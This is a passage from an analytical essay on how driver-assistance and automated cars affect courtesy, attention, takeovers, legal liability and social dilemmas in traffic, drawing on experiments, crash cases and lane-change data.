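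The payoffs offer a simpler explanation. After an automatic stop, two stubborn drivers could still crash and earn nothing, so each still had a reason to care what the other would do. Automatic steering removed that reason. The researchers also tested cars with both systems to separate the two explanations. In those cars, a driver who refused to yield went through an automatic stop, then a 75% cut in speed and then an automatic swerve, which together cost more than swerving by hand. If the total cost were 0.80, for example, two drivers who went straight would get 0.70 each. Yielding to a stubborn driver would again be better, at 0.90, while taking turns would still average 1.20.

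Without messages, drivers with both automatic braking and automatic steering gave way about as often as drivers with braking alone, so payoffs explain much of the behaviour. But being able to send messages raised turn-taking to 32.0% of rounds among drivers with braking alone, while it stayed at 5.3% among drivers with both systems, who sent a message only 17.7% of the time. Many of them kept going straight because they knew they couldn't crash head-on, and then lost time to the stop and the slow swerve. Shirado et al. take this as a sign that automatic steering also weakens people's sense of having a problem to solve together.

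That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. In the illustration, a driver with both systems loses 0.20 when neither driver yields, whereas a manual driver loses 0.90. Even with the payoffs in the right order, drivers with both systems are under much less pressure to reach an understanding. The samples are also small. A share of 5.3% is eight rounds out of 150, and what a pair does in one round depends heavily on the round before, so the number of pairs, 15, matters more than the number of rounds.

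Advice is a lighter form of support than automatic braking. In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025) let some players consult a chatbot while playing a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. In the trust game, one player sends money, which the experimenter multiplies, and the other decides how much to return. Among 484 participants, access to the chatbot did not significantly change how much people cooperated. This fits the idea that people keep cooperating when they still make the decision themselves, but the chatbot also left the payoffs unchanged, which may explain the result too. Players without a chatbot saw those who had one as more competitive and less warm, and in the trust game they expected less cooperation from them. Drivers might similarly expect less courtesy from the driver of a car they know has advanced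 assistance, whatever that driver intends.

### After the steering goes off

The remaining 30 pairs in the 2023 experiment, all of whom could send messages, played five rounds with automatic steering and five without it, in one order or the other. Pairs that began with manual driving quickly changed their behavior when automatic steering came on. They drove faster, swerved later, sent fewer messages and gave way much less. Pairs that began with automatic steering barely changed when they lost it. Their speed and use of messages stayed much the same, and they did not give way significantly more often than the researchers would have expected if automatic steering had stayed on.

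Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, cite this design as a way to find effects on reciprocity that measures of immediate performance would miss. Automatic steering would look like a complete success if judged only by arrival times and crashes.

The delay could matter to someone who drives a well-equipped car all week and then borrows an older one. People did not return at once to giving way, but five rounds is a short time to build a new habit with a stranger, and a slow recovery could easily have gone undetected with 15 pairs. The experiment also leaves open how long the effect would last and, because each player had the same partner throughout, whether it would carry over to encounters with other people.

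### Real cars and virtual cars

A follow-up, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), tested whether it matters that the cars physically exist. In this study, 240 people in 120 pairs played the same ten-round game. Half the pairs drove the robot cars, and half drove virtual cars in a computer-generated copy of the landscape. All the players watched through a browser, without headsets, and the researchers closely matched the view and handling of the real and virtual cars. They also checked that players knew whether their car was real. Half of each group had automatic steering, and half could send the two messages, which again made eight combinations of 15 pairs.

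The results without automatic steering were as follows.

| Cars and messages | Rounds with a crash | Rounds with turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual, no messages | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| Real, no messages | 11.3% | 4.7% |
| Virtual, with messages | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Real, with messages | 10.7% | 24.7% |

People crashed less when they knew the cars were real. They also swerved later, which left the other driver less time to take advantage. Without messages, they took turns less often than people with virtual cars. Messages helped much more in the real setting, where players were more inclined to tell the other driver they were giving way.

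With automatic steering, no pair took turns, whether the cars were real or virtual and whether or not the players could communicate. The share of drivers who swerved before the warning fell from 37.9% to 6.6%. One driver wrote afterwards that they were not "really concerned about the other driver", while players who drove real cars manually often wrote about the pair as "we". Those comments are better evidence of a change in attitude than the angles are. Automatic steering also raised earnings over the ten rounds by about $1.23, from a baseline of $5.12, and made people more satisfied with their own driving.

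The follow-up adds less independent evidence than its size suggests. Its robot-car results are nearly identical to those in the 2023 paper, and the researchers registered the plan for that half of the study in 2022, so the two papers may share data. The virtual-car half is new, and automatic steering eliminated turn-taking there too. Without messages, turn-taking had been more common among virtual cars than among real ones.

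In the talk *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, Shirado (2025) used the term "AI-powered individualism" for cases where cars coordinate successfully even though their drivers are unwilling to. For example, two cars that veer apart at the last moment look well coordinated, although neither driver has considered the other.

### From robot cars to roads

The finding soon reached a wider public in a looser form. CarSifu's *Study* (2024), a news agency report on a motoring site, opened with park assist, automatic distance control and pre-crash warnings, then said that machine-aided driving could be making people less cooperative in traffic. The 2023 experiment tested neither park assist nor distance control, and even its manual cars had warnings. Automatic braking, the assistance most like what many new cars already have, made drivers give way more often.

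The steering feature is hard to match to anything drivers do on a real road. It activated only when a player drove straight at another car, which players with the system did in most rounds. They had practised with it beforehand and knew what it would do. In a real car, emergency steering is a last resort that most owners will seldom or never experience. Shirado et al. class their systems as Level 1 and 2 automation, but the systems act more like the emergency features that SAE International leaves off its scale. A driver who doubted that the system would work would have more reason to yield, and the researchers acknowledge that errors could produce different behaviour.

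The stakes were also lower in the game, where a crash cost a player less than a cup of coffee. On a real lane, an automatic swerve at 60 km/h might put the car in a ditch or into a cyclist, so its expected cost c* would probably exceed that of slowing down and pulling over. The best choice would then still depend on what the other driver does, and the game would still be chicken. This is a reason to expect less reckless driving on roads than in the experiment. The effect is more likely to appear where the automatic manoeuvre is low-risk and routine, for instance if a car could edge past others in a crowded car park without its driver having to look at anyone.

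Both players in a pair always had the same system, whereas drivers on a real road have different cars. If only one of two oncoming cars had automatic steering and neither driver yielded, the car with automatic steering would leave the road and the other would drive on without losing any time. The driver without the system would gain the most from refusing to yield, provided they knew that the other car had it.

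The players were also experienced online workers in the United States, and they met the same partner ten times in about 18 minutes, which makes them more like neighbours on a shared lane than strangers on a motorway. Drivers who never meet again cannot take turns, so courtesy between them depends on local custom or on a general expectation that somebody else will return the favour. Shirado et al. mention the "Pittsburgh left", the custom of letting a driver waiting to turn left go first when the lights change. Their experiment can't show whether driver assistance would weaken such customs, because no player could learn from a third driver or pass a courtesy on to one.

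These limits don't make the reduction in crashes less valuable. Two neighbours who both pull onto the verge every morning lose a few seconds each, while a head-on collision can kill them. A system that reliably prevented such collisions would be worth having even if it ended turn-taking on every narrow lane. The more serious worry is that drivers who get used to not yielding might still not yield when they drive a car that cannot swerve for them.

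## What happens when the car drives but a person must answer for it?

Players in the steering game could leave the last-moment swerve to the car because the swerve always worked, but supervised driving systems sometimes fail. When one does, the person in the driver's seat has to notice, take over within seconds and, in most places, answer for the result. Courtesy depends on the same attention, since a supervisor looking at a phone won't see a driver waiting to merge or a pedestrian waiting to cross.

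### Why watching is harder than driving

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before ordinary cars could steer themselves. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the rest to a human operator, who typically had to watch for failures and take over when one occurred.

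People are bad at this kind of watching. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch something that rarely changed for more than about half an hour. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when it stops working. And when a computer decides faster and on more information than its operators can, they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall.

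Taking over is also hard because skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. The expert also lacks a current picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, whereas a supervisor in an emergency may have only seconds. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job calls for more skill than usual. Because supervisors get less practice as automation improves, Bainbridge suggested that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training.

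She recommended that a process should stop itself if it can do so cheaply and safely, and that failures which develop within seconds should have a reliable automatic response. Level 4 cars broadly follow this advice, but Level 2 cars do not, even though a car on a motorway can get into trouble within seconds. The half-hour limit may not apply to drivers, because the view through a windscreen changes more than a control panel does and most owners still drive by hand some of the time. But drivers have little reason to watch closely once their car has handled a thousand bends correctly.

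### What supervising drivers do with their attention

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent volunteers cars fitted with cameras for a month. In one of the two studies described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 29 people drove a 2017 Volvo whose Pilot Assist system steered and controlled speed on highways. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. The researchers split them into three groups because Volvo updated the software during the project. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time when using the system throughout the month.

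Volvo and Tesla both required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and Tesla's system checked by sensing small turning forces. In the other study, 14 people who had never used such software drove a 2020 Tesla for a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot engaged. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Roughly half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Between the first and fourth weeks, first-stage warnings per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while warnings that escalated because the driver was slow to respond fell by 64%.

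The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time, which the system rewarded, but nudging is a weak substitute for watching the road. As the weeks went on, they also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the warnings. The samples are small, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 times that Autopilot locked a driver out. Both cars are also old by now, and a system that tracks the driver's eyes would be harder to satisfy with a nudge.

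Design can encourage drivers to step in. Mueller, a researcher at IIHS, surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation from four manufacturers. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane. Owners of cars with this shared control were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would stay hands-free where most people would feel uneasy, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Mueller suggested that people hesitate to intervene when they will have to switch the automation back on afterwards. The survey recorded what owners said they would do, and people who buy different brands may differ in other ways.

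Reduced attention affects courtesy before it affects crashes. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), 48 British drivers in a simulator drove on an urban road by hand or supervised a system that steered and controlled speed but could not detect hazards. A pedestrian might walk towards the kerb, then stop or cross. Most people reacted before the situation became dangerous when driving by hand, but tended to wait until it had when supervising. Slowing a little for someone who might want to cross is much of what people mean by considerate driving, and supervisors postpone that kind of action. A real car that detects pedestrians might slow down by itself, so the loss of courtesy depends on how well its software anticipates people.

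IIHS has found little evidence in crash records that partial automation makes up for these lapses by driving better. Jessica Jermakian, who runs its vehicle research, told Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that the institute sees no benefit from adaptive cruise control combined with lane centring, although front crash prevention has halved front-to-rear collisions. Adaptive cruise control may still make drivers more considerate in one respect, because field tests have linked it to longer following gaps and less tailgating.

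### The seconds around a takeover

Researchers have timed takeovers mostly in simulators of Level 3 cars, in which the software asks the person to take control. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and defined takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. One review they drew on covered 520 cases, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds and study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car at 120 km/h covers about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 660 metres in 19.79 seconds.

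Some drivers respond much more slowly than average, so a warning timed for the average driver leaves many people too little time. But drivers may dismiss very early warnings as false alarms. Liang and colleagues therefore proposed that cars predict how long each driver will need and add a safety margin.

Cars in the supervised category often give far less notice, or none. Real-car tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* included situations that the lane-keeping software could not handle. Two cars asked the driver to take over about half a second before the car left the lane. A driver who waited for that request would have had almost no chance of correcting the steering, so the warning helped only drivers who were already watching.

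In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, each with ten seconds of video and vehicle data before and after the system switched off. They excluded planned manoeuvres, such as turns and stops at red lights, and unclear cases, then analysed the remaining 6,206. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act while the system was still on. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, partly because of how the systems react to a pedal.

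Wang and Zhou then looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still catching up with the vehicle ahead. They measured time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 78.5% of these cases, the lowest time to collision came in the five seconds after the switch-off rather than the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

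A falling time to collision does not prove that the driver responded badly. Suppose the gap is 30 metres and the car is closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, braking at 1.7 m/s² is enough to avoid a crash. But the time to collision rises immediately only if the driver brakes at more than 3.3 m/s² (the square of the closing speed divided by the gap). A driver who brakes at 2.5 m/s² will avoid the crash with 10 metres to spare, but the time to collision will first fall to about 2.8 seconds. We also can't tell from these figures how the software would have performed if the driver had left it on.

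In a separate review of 749 safety-critical events, Wang and Zhou found that 43% involved closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of those, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover.

Wang and Zhou's analysis also suggests that drivers step in partly because the car does not brake as people do. They fitted a model of how drivers brake after taking over and used it to estimate how a person would have driven in the second before. The more urgently the car was closing on the vehicle ahead compared with that estimate, the more likely the driver was to take over soon afterwards, although adding this measure improved predictions only slightly. The dataset comes from people who run openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, in their own cars, though factory systems were driving in about two-thirds of the clips. These enthusiasts may watch more closely than the average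 owner.

### When the person overrides the car

A supervisor can also intervene when the software is doing the right thing. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. According to preliminary findings published on 15 July by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

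Prosecutors have charged the driver, Michael Butler, with manslaughter. According to Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home*, they allege that the car had signalled and begun to turn left towards Butler's next food delivery when he pressed the accelerator and it went straight on. They say he then held the pedal to the floor for about six seconds and never braked. Butler told medical staff that he had passed out, but the complaint says tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack. Investigators also found searches on his phone such as "Tesla fsd too timid".

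People who delegate to a cautious car can override its caution whenever it annoys them. According to the complaint, pressing the accelerator in this mode gives the driver control of speed while the software keeps steering, so a person can make the car drive faster than its designers thought sensible. The override exists for good reasons, such as letting a driver accelerate out of danger. A car could still ask for confirmation before allowing full throttle on a 30 mph street, though this would sometimes delay a driver who really needs it.

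The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, though the data strongly suggest that the driver, not the software, caused the crash. Several news reports nevertheless presented the case as closed, including The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, which summarised the NTSB as saying that the driver was the cause. Avila's family has sued both Butler and Tesla. FOX 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* (2026) reports that the suit accuses Tesla of overstating what the system can do and understating how much supervision it needs. The suit also raises the possibility that the car accelerated by itself, which is hard to reconcile with the pedal data.

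### Whom do people blame?

The Katy crash, as prosecutors describe it, is a "bad intervention". In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge such cases. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian while two drivers, each either a human or a machine, shared control. One drove and the other could step in. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made a mistake, for example when the software failed to stop and the human failed to correct it, they blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

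This second pattern is the usual one in supervised cars. A supervisor who could have prevented the crash has nearly always made some mistake, even if only by looking away, so people blame the software less for its own mistake. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix their systems, and suggested that national rules might work better.

Later experiments support the pattern in part. Beckers and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, found that participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to prevent the crash. Liu and Du (2022), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, found instead that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it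 than when the human had. Perhaps people judge machines harshly when they fail alone but readily shift their attention to a human who should have been watching. Participants in all these studies read short descriptions of crashes, rather than hearing weeks of evidence about design and marketing as a juror would.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this kind of blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had only limited control, which protects the system and the company behind it. She drew on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to handle a situation they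 had rarely practised.

The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car fits her argument well. In 2018, an Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. Uber's software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but never correctly predicted her path, and the company disabled the car's emergency braking whenever its software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

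Vasquez chose to use her phone, so she was not merely a scapegoat, and Butler would be even less of one if the allegations against him are true. Elish's argument applies best when the operator had too little time or information to do better. Prosecutors still find it much easier to charge an individual with recklessness than to show that a company committed a crime, so they will probably keep charging drivers rather than companies.

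Civil courts can divide the blame. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in the Florida Keys when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the car site Electrek.

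The jury left two-thirds of the responsibility with McGee, which is consistent with Awad and colleagues' finding that the human driver gets more of the blame. Contrary to their fear, though, the jury did not let the manufacturer off lightly. Elish's argument would predict that McGee would absorb the blame for Tesla, but he did not, even though he had been plainly careless and Tesla had told the jury that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

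Tesla has asked the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to throw out the verdict. It argued in November 2026 that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs answer that jurors had enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On that view, misleading a driver about how much watching a system needs helps cause the driver to look away. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have backed Tesla. If the court upholds the verdict, they want it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million.

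### Three legal answers

Different rules decide who is responsible for a self-driving car. The table compares responsibility for a supervised car in the United States with responsibility under two rules for cars that need less human help.

| | Who answers for breaking traffic law | Who compensates a victim |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised car, United States | The person in the driver's seat | The driver, and the manufacturer if a court finds it partly at fault |
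| Authorised self-driving car, Britain | The authorised company, while the software is driving | The car's insurer, which can reclaim the money from whoever was at fault |
| Driverless car, California | The manufacturer, which receives a notice from the police | The company, through an ordinary claim |

The American rule for supervised cars is simple to apply at the roadside because the driver is responsible. In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver blamed Full Self-Driving, but police said drivers remain legally responsible whichever assistance is on, according to SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding*. A month earlier, Tesla had removed a setting that let drivers cap how far the software exceeded the speed limit. Drivers can still brake or drive by hand, but they are now responsible for a speed that Tesla has more control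 over.

US safety regulators can look at the same behaviour across a whole fleet. The Next Web reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in 2025 into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using self-driving technology. A recall would change the software in every car, while a speeding ticket corrects one driver at most.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a government regulator will decide which cars can drive themselves safely without a person watching. Each of these cars must have a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for driving offences such as speeding while the car drives itself. The user must still insure the car, wear a seat belt and take over when the car asks, and loses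 this immunity once the time allowed for taking over has run out. Drivers using a supervised system such as Tesla's have no such immunity, and the Act makes it an offence to market a car as self-driving without authorisation.

An earlier law of 2018 covers compensation. The victim claims from the car's insurer without having to prove that the software was faulty, and the insurer can pursue the manufacturer. The insurer does not have to compensate the person in charge if the crash was caused entirely by that person's negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. The law thus treats the choice to delegate as something a person can do carelessly. The government announced in 2025 that it aimed to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

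In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Assembly Bill 1777, which the state had passed a year earlier, lets police send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" from July 2026. The notice carries no fine, but it gives the Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants the manufacturer's permits, a record of its cars' violations. The department has stronger powers than any traffic officer, as Waymo found when California barred its cars from freeways in November 2026.

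### How liability changes what people and companies do

Making the supervising driver liable should in theory lead people to delegate less or watch more closely. But the evidence on attention suggests that the threat of a fine can change only what a driver can control. A driver can put the phone away, choose a lower speed or leave the software off in town, but cannot stay fully alert for three hours with nothing to do, whatever the fine. And because the software is convenient on every trip while tickets and crashes are rare, many people will accept the risk without much thought.

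If drivers carried all the liability, manufacturers would have less reason to build better attention monitoring, which annoys customers and costs money. The Benavides verdict shows how much partial liability can strengthen that incentive. The full $243 million comes to about $140 for each of Tesla's 1.74 million paying users of Full Self-Driving, and the compensation alone to about $25. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the appeals court such awards encourage innovation by giving companies a reason to make safer products. Manufacturers' groups disagree. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports one association's argument that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless behaviour by drivers.

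The manufacturers have a point about driver behaviour they cannot influence, such as deliberately flooring the accelerator. Their point is weaker for inattention, because warnings, camera monitoring and the system's name all affect how closely people watch. Liability would encourage the most useful changes if it depended on whether the manufacturer could influence the driver's behaviour, and a jury that splits responsibility by percentage can roughly make that distinction.

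Britain's rule makes delegation more attractive because owners gain free time without fear of prosecution. It gives the company reason to make the car drive carefully, but also to hand control back early in difficult places, so that the person is driving when something happens. The car could request a takeover just before a crowded junction, where a distracted person is least ready and courtesy matters most. Rules on how much warning the car must give therefore affect both who bears the risk and how safe the takeover is. American crash reporting rules limit a similar tactic by requiring companies to report serious crashes if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before.

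California's notices give a company reason to avoid anything a police officer might see and write down, such as blocking a junction. They give it no reason to make its cars let others merge, because refusing to do so, even for miles, breaks no rule. Fear of notices could even make some cars less courteous. A human driver may briefly cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room, but a company that expects a notice for each crossing may program its cars to stay behind the cyclist or squeeze past inside the lane.

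British law comes closer to covering inconsiderate driving itself. Its offence of careless driving includes driving "without reasonable consideration for other persons", provided that somebody was inconvenienced. Prosecutors' examples include splashing pedestrians and dazzling oncoming drivers with undipped headlights. Leaving headlights undipped is the selfish choice in the prisoner's dilemma between drivers who meet on an unlit road. Under the 2024 Act, regulators can act against the authorised company when its car does something that would have been an offence if a human had been driving, so in principle a company could face sanctions for a car that drives inconsiderately. Police seldom see a pedestrian being splashed, and few people would report it. But automated cars record their surroundings, and a regulator with access to those recordings could count how often a fleet forced others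 to brake.

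## How often do human drivers and automated cars face a real social dilemma?

Researchers have used recordings from automated cars to estimate how often drivers must choose between their own interest and everyone's. Earlier evidence came from traffic simulations, where such dilemmas often appeared on moderately busy roads.

### Dilemmas on simulated roads

Tanimoto, Kukida and colleagues (2014), in *Traffic Flow Simulation Dovetailed with Evolutionary Game Theory*, simulated a looped two-lane road with no junctions or bottlenecks. Cooperators always kept to their lane, while defectors changed lanes to get ahead. The researchers ran the simulation with different fixed mixes of the two, from all cooperators to all defectors. Each type's payoff was its average speed, and society's payoff was the total flow of traffic.

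Suppose cars average 60 km/h when everyone keeps to their lane, and a lone lane-changer gets 65. When everyone changes lanes, the extra braking slows them all to 50, and a lone lane-keeper gets 45. A driver always goes 5 km/h faster by changing lanes, but when everyone does it they all drive 10 km/h slower than if nobody had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

Whether drivers faced a social dilemma depended on how crowded the road was. At 10% of the maximum density, cars rarely needed to change lanes and the mix made no difference. In a jam, at 60%, changing lanes helped everyone, because a car that moved into a small gap used space that would have stayed empty. Prisoner's dilemmas and close variants appeared only between roughly 15% and 25%, and not at every density in that range. The simulation produced a weak one at 15.5% and a stronger one at 21.1%, but at 17.9%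 more lane-changing was better for everyone. The worst dilemmas arose where traffic was dense but still flowing well, because one driver who changes lanes there may lead others to follow, which causes a jam.

Other simulations also contain dilemmas, but the kind depends on how the drivers are programmed to behave. In *Complex traffic flow that allows lane-changing and hampering intrinsically contains social-dilemma structures*, Iwamura and Tanimoto found chicken games as well as prisoner's dilemmas when drivers could block each other's lane changes. In *A dilemma study of the traffic flow system* (2025), Sueyoshi, Hossain and Tanimoto found that tailgating to push the car ahead out of the way produced prisoner's dilemmas of varying strength. In the overtaking model of *Social dilemma in traffic with heterogeneous drivers* (2020), the dilemma came from sharp braking at the end of the manoeuvre.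 Software that merges smoothly might therefore remove some dilemmas even if drivers were no more generous.

Choosing a car can also be a social dilemma. Tanimoto, Futamata and Tanaka (2020), in *Automated vehicle control systems need to solve social dilemmas to be disseminated*, simulated roads shared by human-driven cars and cars with adaptive cruise control. Traffic flowed best when every car was automated, but when only a few were, the human-driven cars were faster. Switching to an automated car is therefore a stag hunt, in which nobody gains by going first.

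### Sorting real lane changes

Simulated drivers follow programmed rules, so these results can't show how often real drivers face a dilemma. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, tried to measure that with 7,636 lane changes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of 20-second clips that record the movements of Waymo's cars and the road users around them in six US cities. The researchers excluded lane changes at junctions or during turns, and kept only those with a car both ahead and behind in the new lane. They treated each lane change as a game between the lane-changer and the car behind it.

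Both cars were human-driven in 5,397 lane changes. In 1,706, a human driver moved in front of a Waymo, and in 533, a Waymo moved in front of a human driver. The data contained no lane changes between two Waymos.

Chung and colleagues sorted the lane-changers into two groups by ten measures of their movement, and sorted the cars behind by four measures. They used k-means clustering, which puts each item in the group whose average it most resembles. They named the groups after looking at the averages, instead of defining cooperation in advance.

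| Average for the group | Labelled cooperative | Labelled defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-changer: time taken | 4.6 s | 3.6 s |
| Lane-changer: change in speed | −0.2 m/s | +1.4 m/s |
| Lane-changer: angle when crossing the line | 4.1° | 6.3° |
| Car behind: change in speed | −5.0 m/s | +1.5 m/s |
| Car behind: hardest braking | 3.0 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² |

By these labels, Waymo's cars cooperated more often than human drivers, both when changing lanes (69.0% of cases, compared with 57.9%) and when they were the car behind (33.1%, compared with 26.1%). Human drivers behind also cooperated more often when a Waymo moved in front of them (32.5%) than when another person did (25.5%). These raw shares may partly reflect where Waymos drive and how much room they leave.

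The labels are also open to doubt. A car behind counts as cooperative if it slows down a lot, on average by 18 km/h. Its driver may be making room, but may also be stopping for a red light or braking because the lane-changer left no alternative. The sorting used only the car's own movements, so it could not distinguish these cases. Chung and colleagues accept that the names are open to interpretation, but argue that the payoffs, not the names, determine whether an event is a dilemma. But swapping the names also swaps the payoffs. Reversing the labels in a prisoner's dilemma makes mutual "cooperation" worse than mutual "defection", so the game no longer counts as a dilemma.

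A more basic problem with the comparison between people and machines is that people may have driven some of the "automated" cars in the study. According to Waymo's *FAQ*, the company's open data mix manual and autonomous driving without marking which is which, so nobody should use them to judge how any real vehicle behaves.

### Working backwards from choices to payoffs

In a simulation, researchers can use a driver's speed as the payoff, but Chung and colleagues had to infer payoffs from what drivers did. They assumed that just before a lane change, each driver observes eleven quantities, such as speeds, accelerations and gaps, and values each possible outcome as a weighted sum of them. They then estimated the weights that best explained the observed choices.

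Their model allows for mistakes. It assumes that drivers usually pick the better option but sometimes don't, and that each considers how likely the other is to cooperate. Let p be that likelihood, and let R, S, T and P be the payoffs for mutual cooperation, cooperating alone, defecting alone and mutual defection. Then:

- advantage of cooperating = p(R − T) + (1 − p)(S − P)
- probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × advantage))

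The number λ measures how consistently a driver picks the better option, and at zero the choice is a coin toss. The researchers set P to zero as a baseline and estimated the rest. This gave them a payoff table for every event. For one lane change between two human drivers, it looked like this, with the lane-changer's payoff first:

| | Car behind cooperates | Car behind defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Lane-changer cooperates** | −0.03, −1.96 | −0.14, −1.94 |
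| **Lane-changer defects** | −0.43, 2.08 | 0, 0 |

Neither driver faces a social dilemma here, because both do better when neither cooperates than when both do. The 2.08 is another example of why the labels are awkward. If the lane-changer cuts in sharply, the driver behind gains a lot by slowing down, as anyone would to avoid a collision.

### How many dilemmas?

Chung and colleagues tested every event for a dilemma twice, once from each driver's side.

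| Lane-changer and car behind | Events | Dilemma for the lane-changer | Dilemma for the car behind | Dilemma for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, human | 5,397 | 3.8% | 9.2% | 33 events |
| Human, Waymo | 1,706 | 2.6% | 15.1% | None |
| Waymo, human | 533 | 3.4% | 17.4% | None |
| All | 7,636 | 3.5% | 11.1% | 33 events |

Most of the dilemmas were stag hunts or prisoner's dilemmas. Lane-changers faced 180 stag hunts, 85 prisoner's dilemmas and 4 chicken games. The cars behind them faced 413, 381 and 54, respectively. The car behind faced a dilemma more often when one of the two cars was a Waymo.

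In a textbook social dilemma, both players would be better off if both cooperated. Only the events in the table's last column fit this definition. They make up 0.4% of all events, and all of them were between human drivers. In the other events, one driver would gain from mutual cooperation, while the other either wouldn't gain or had no reason to defect.

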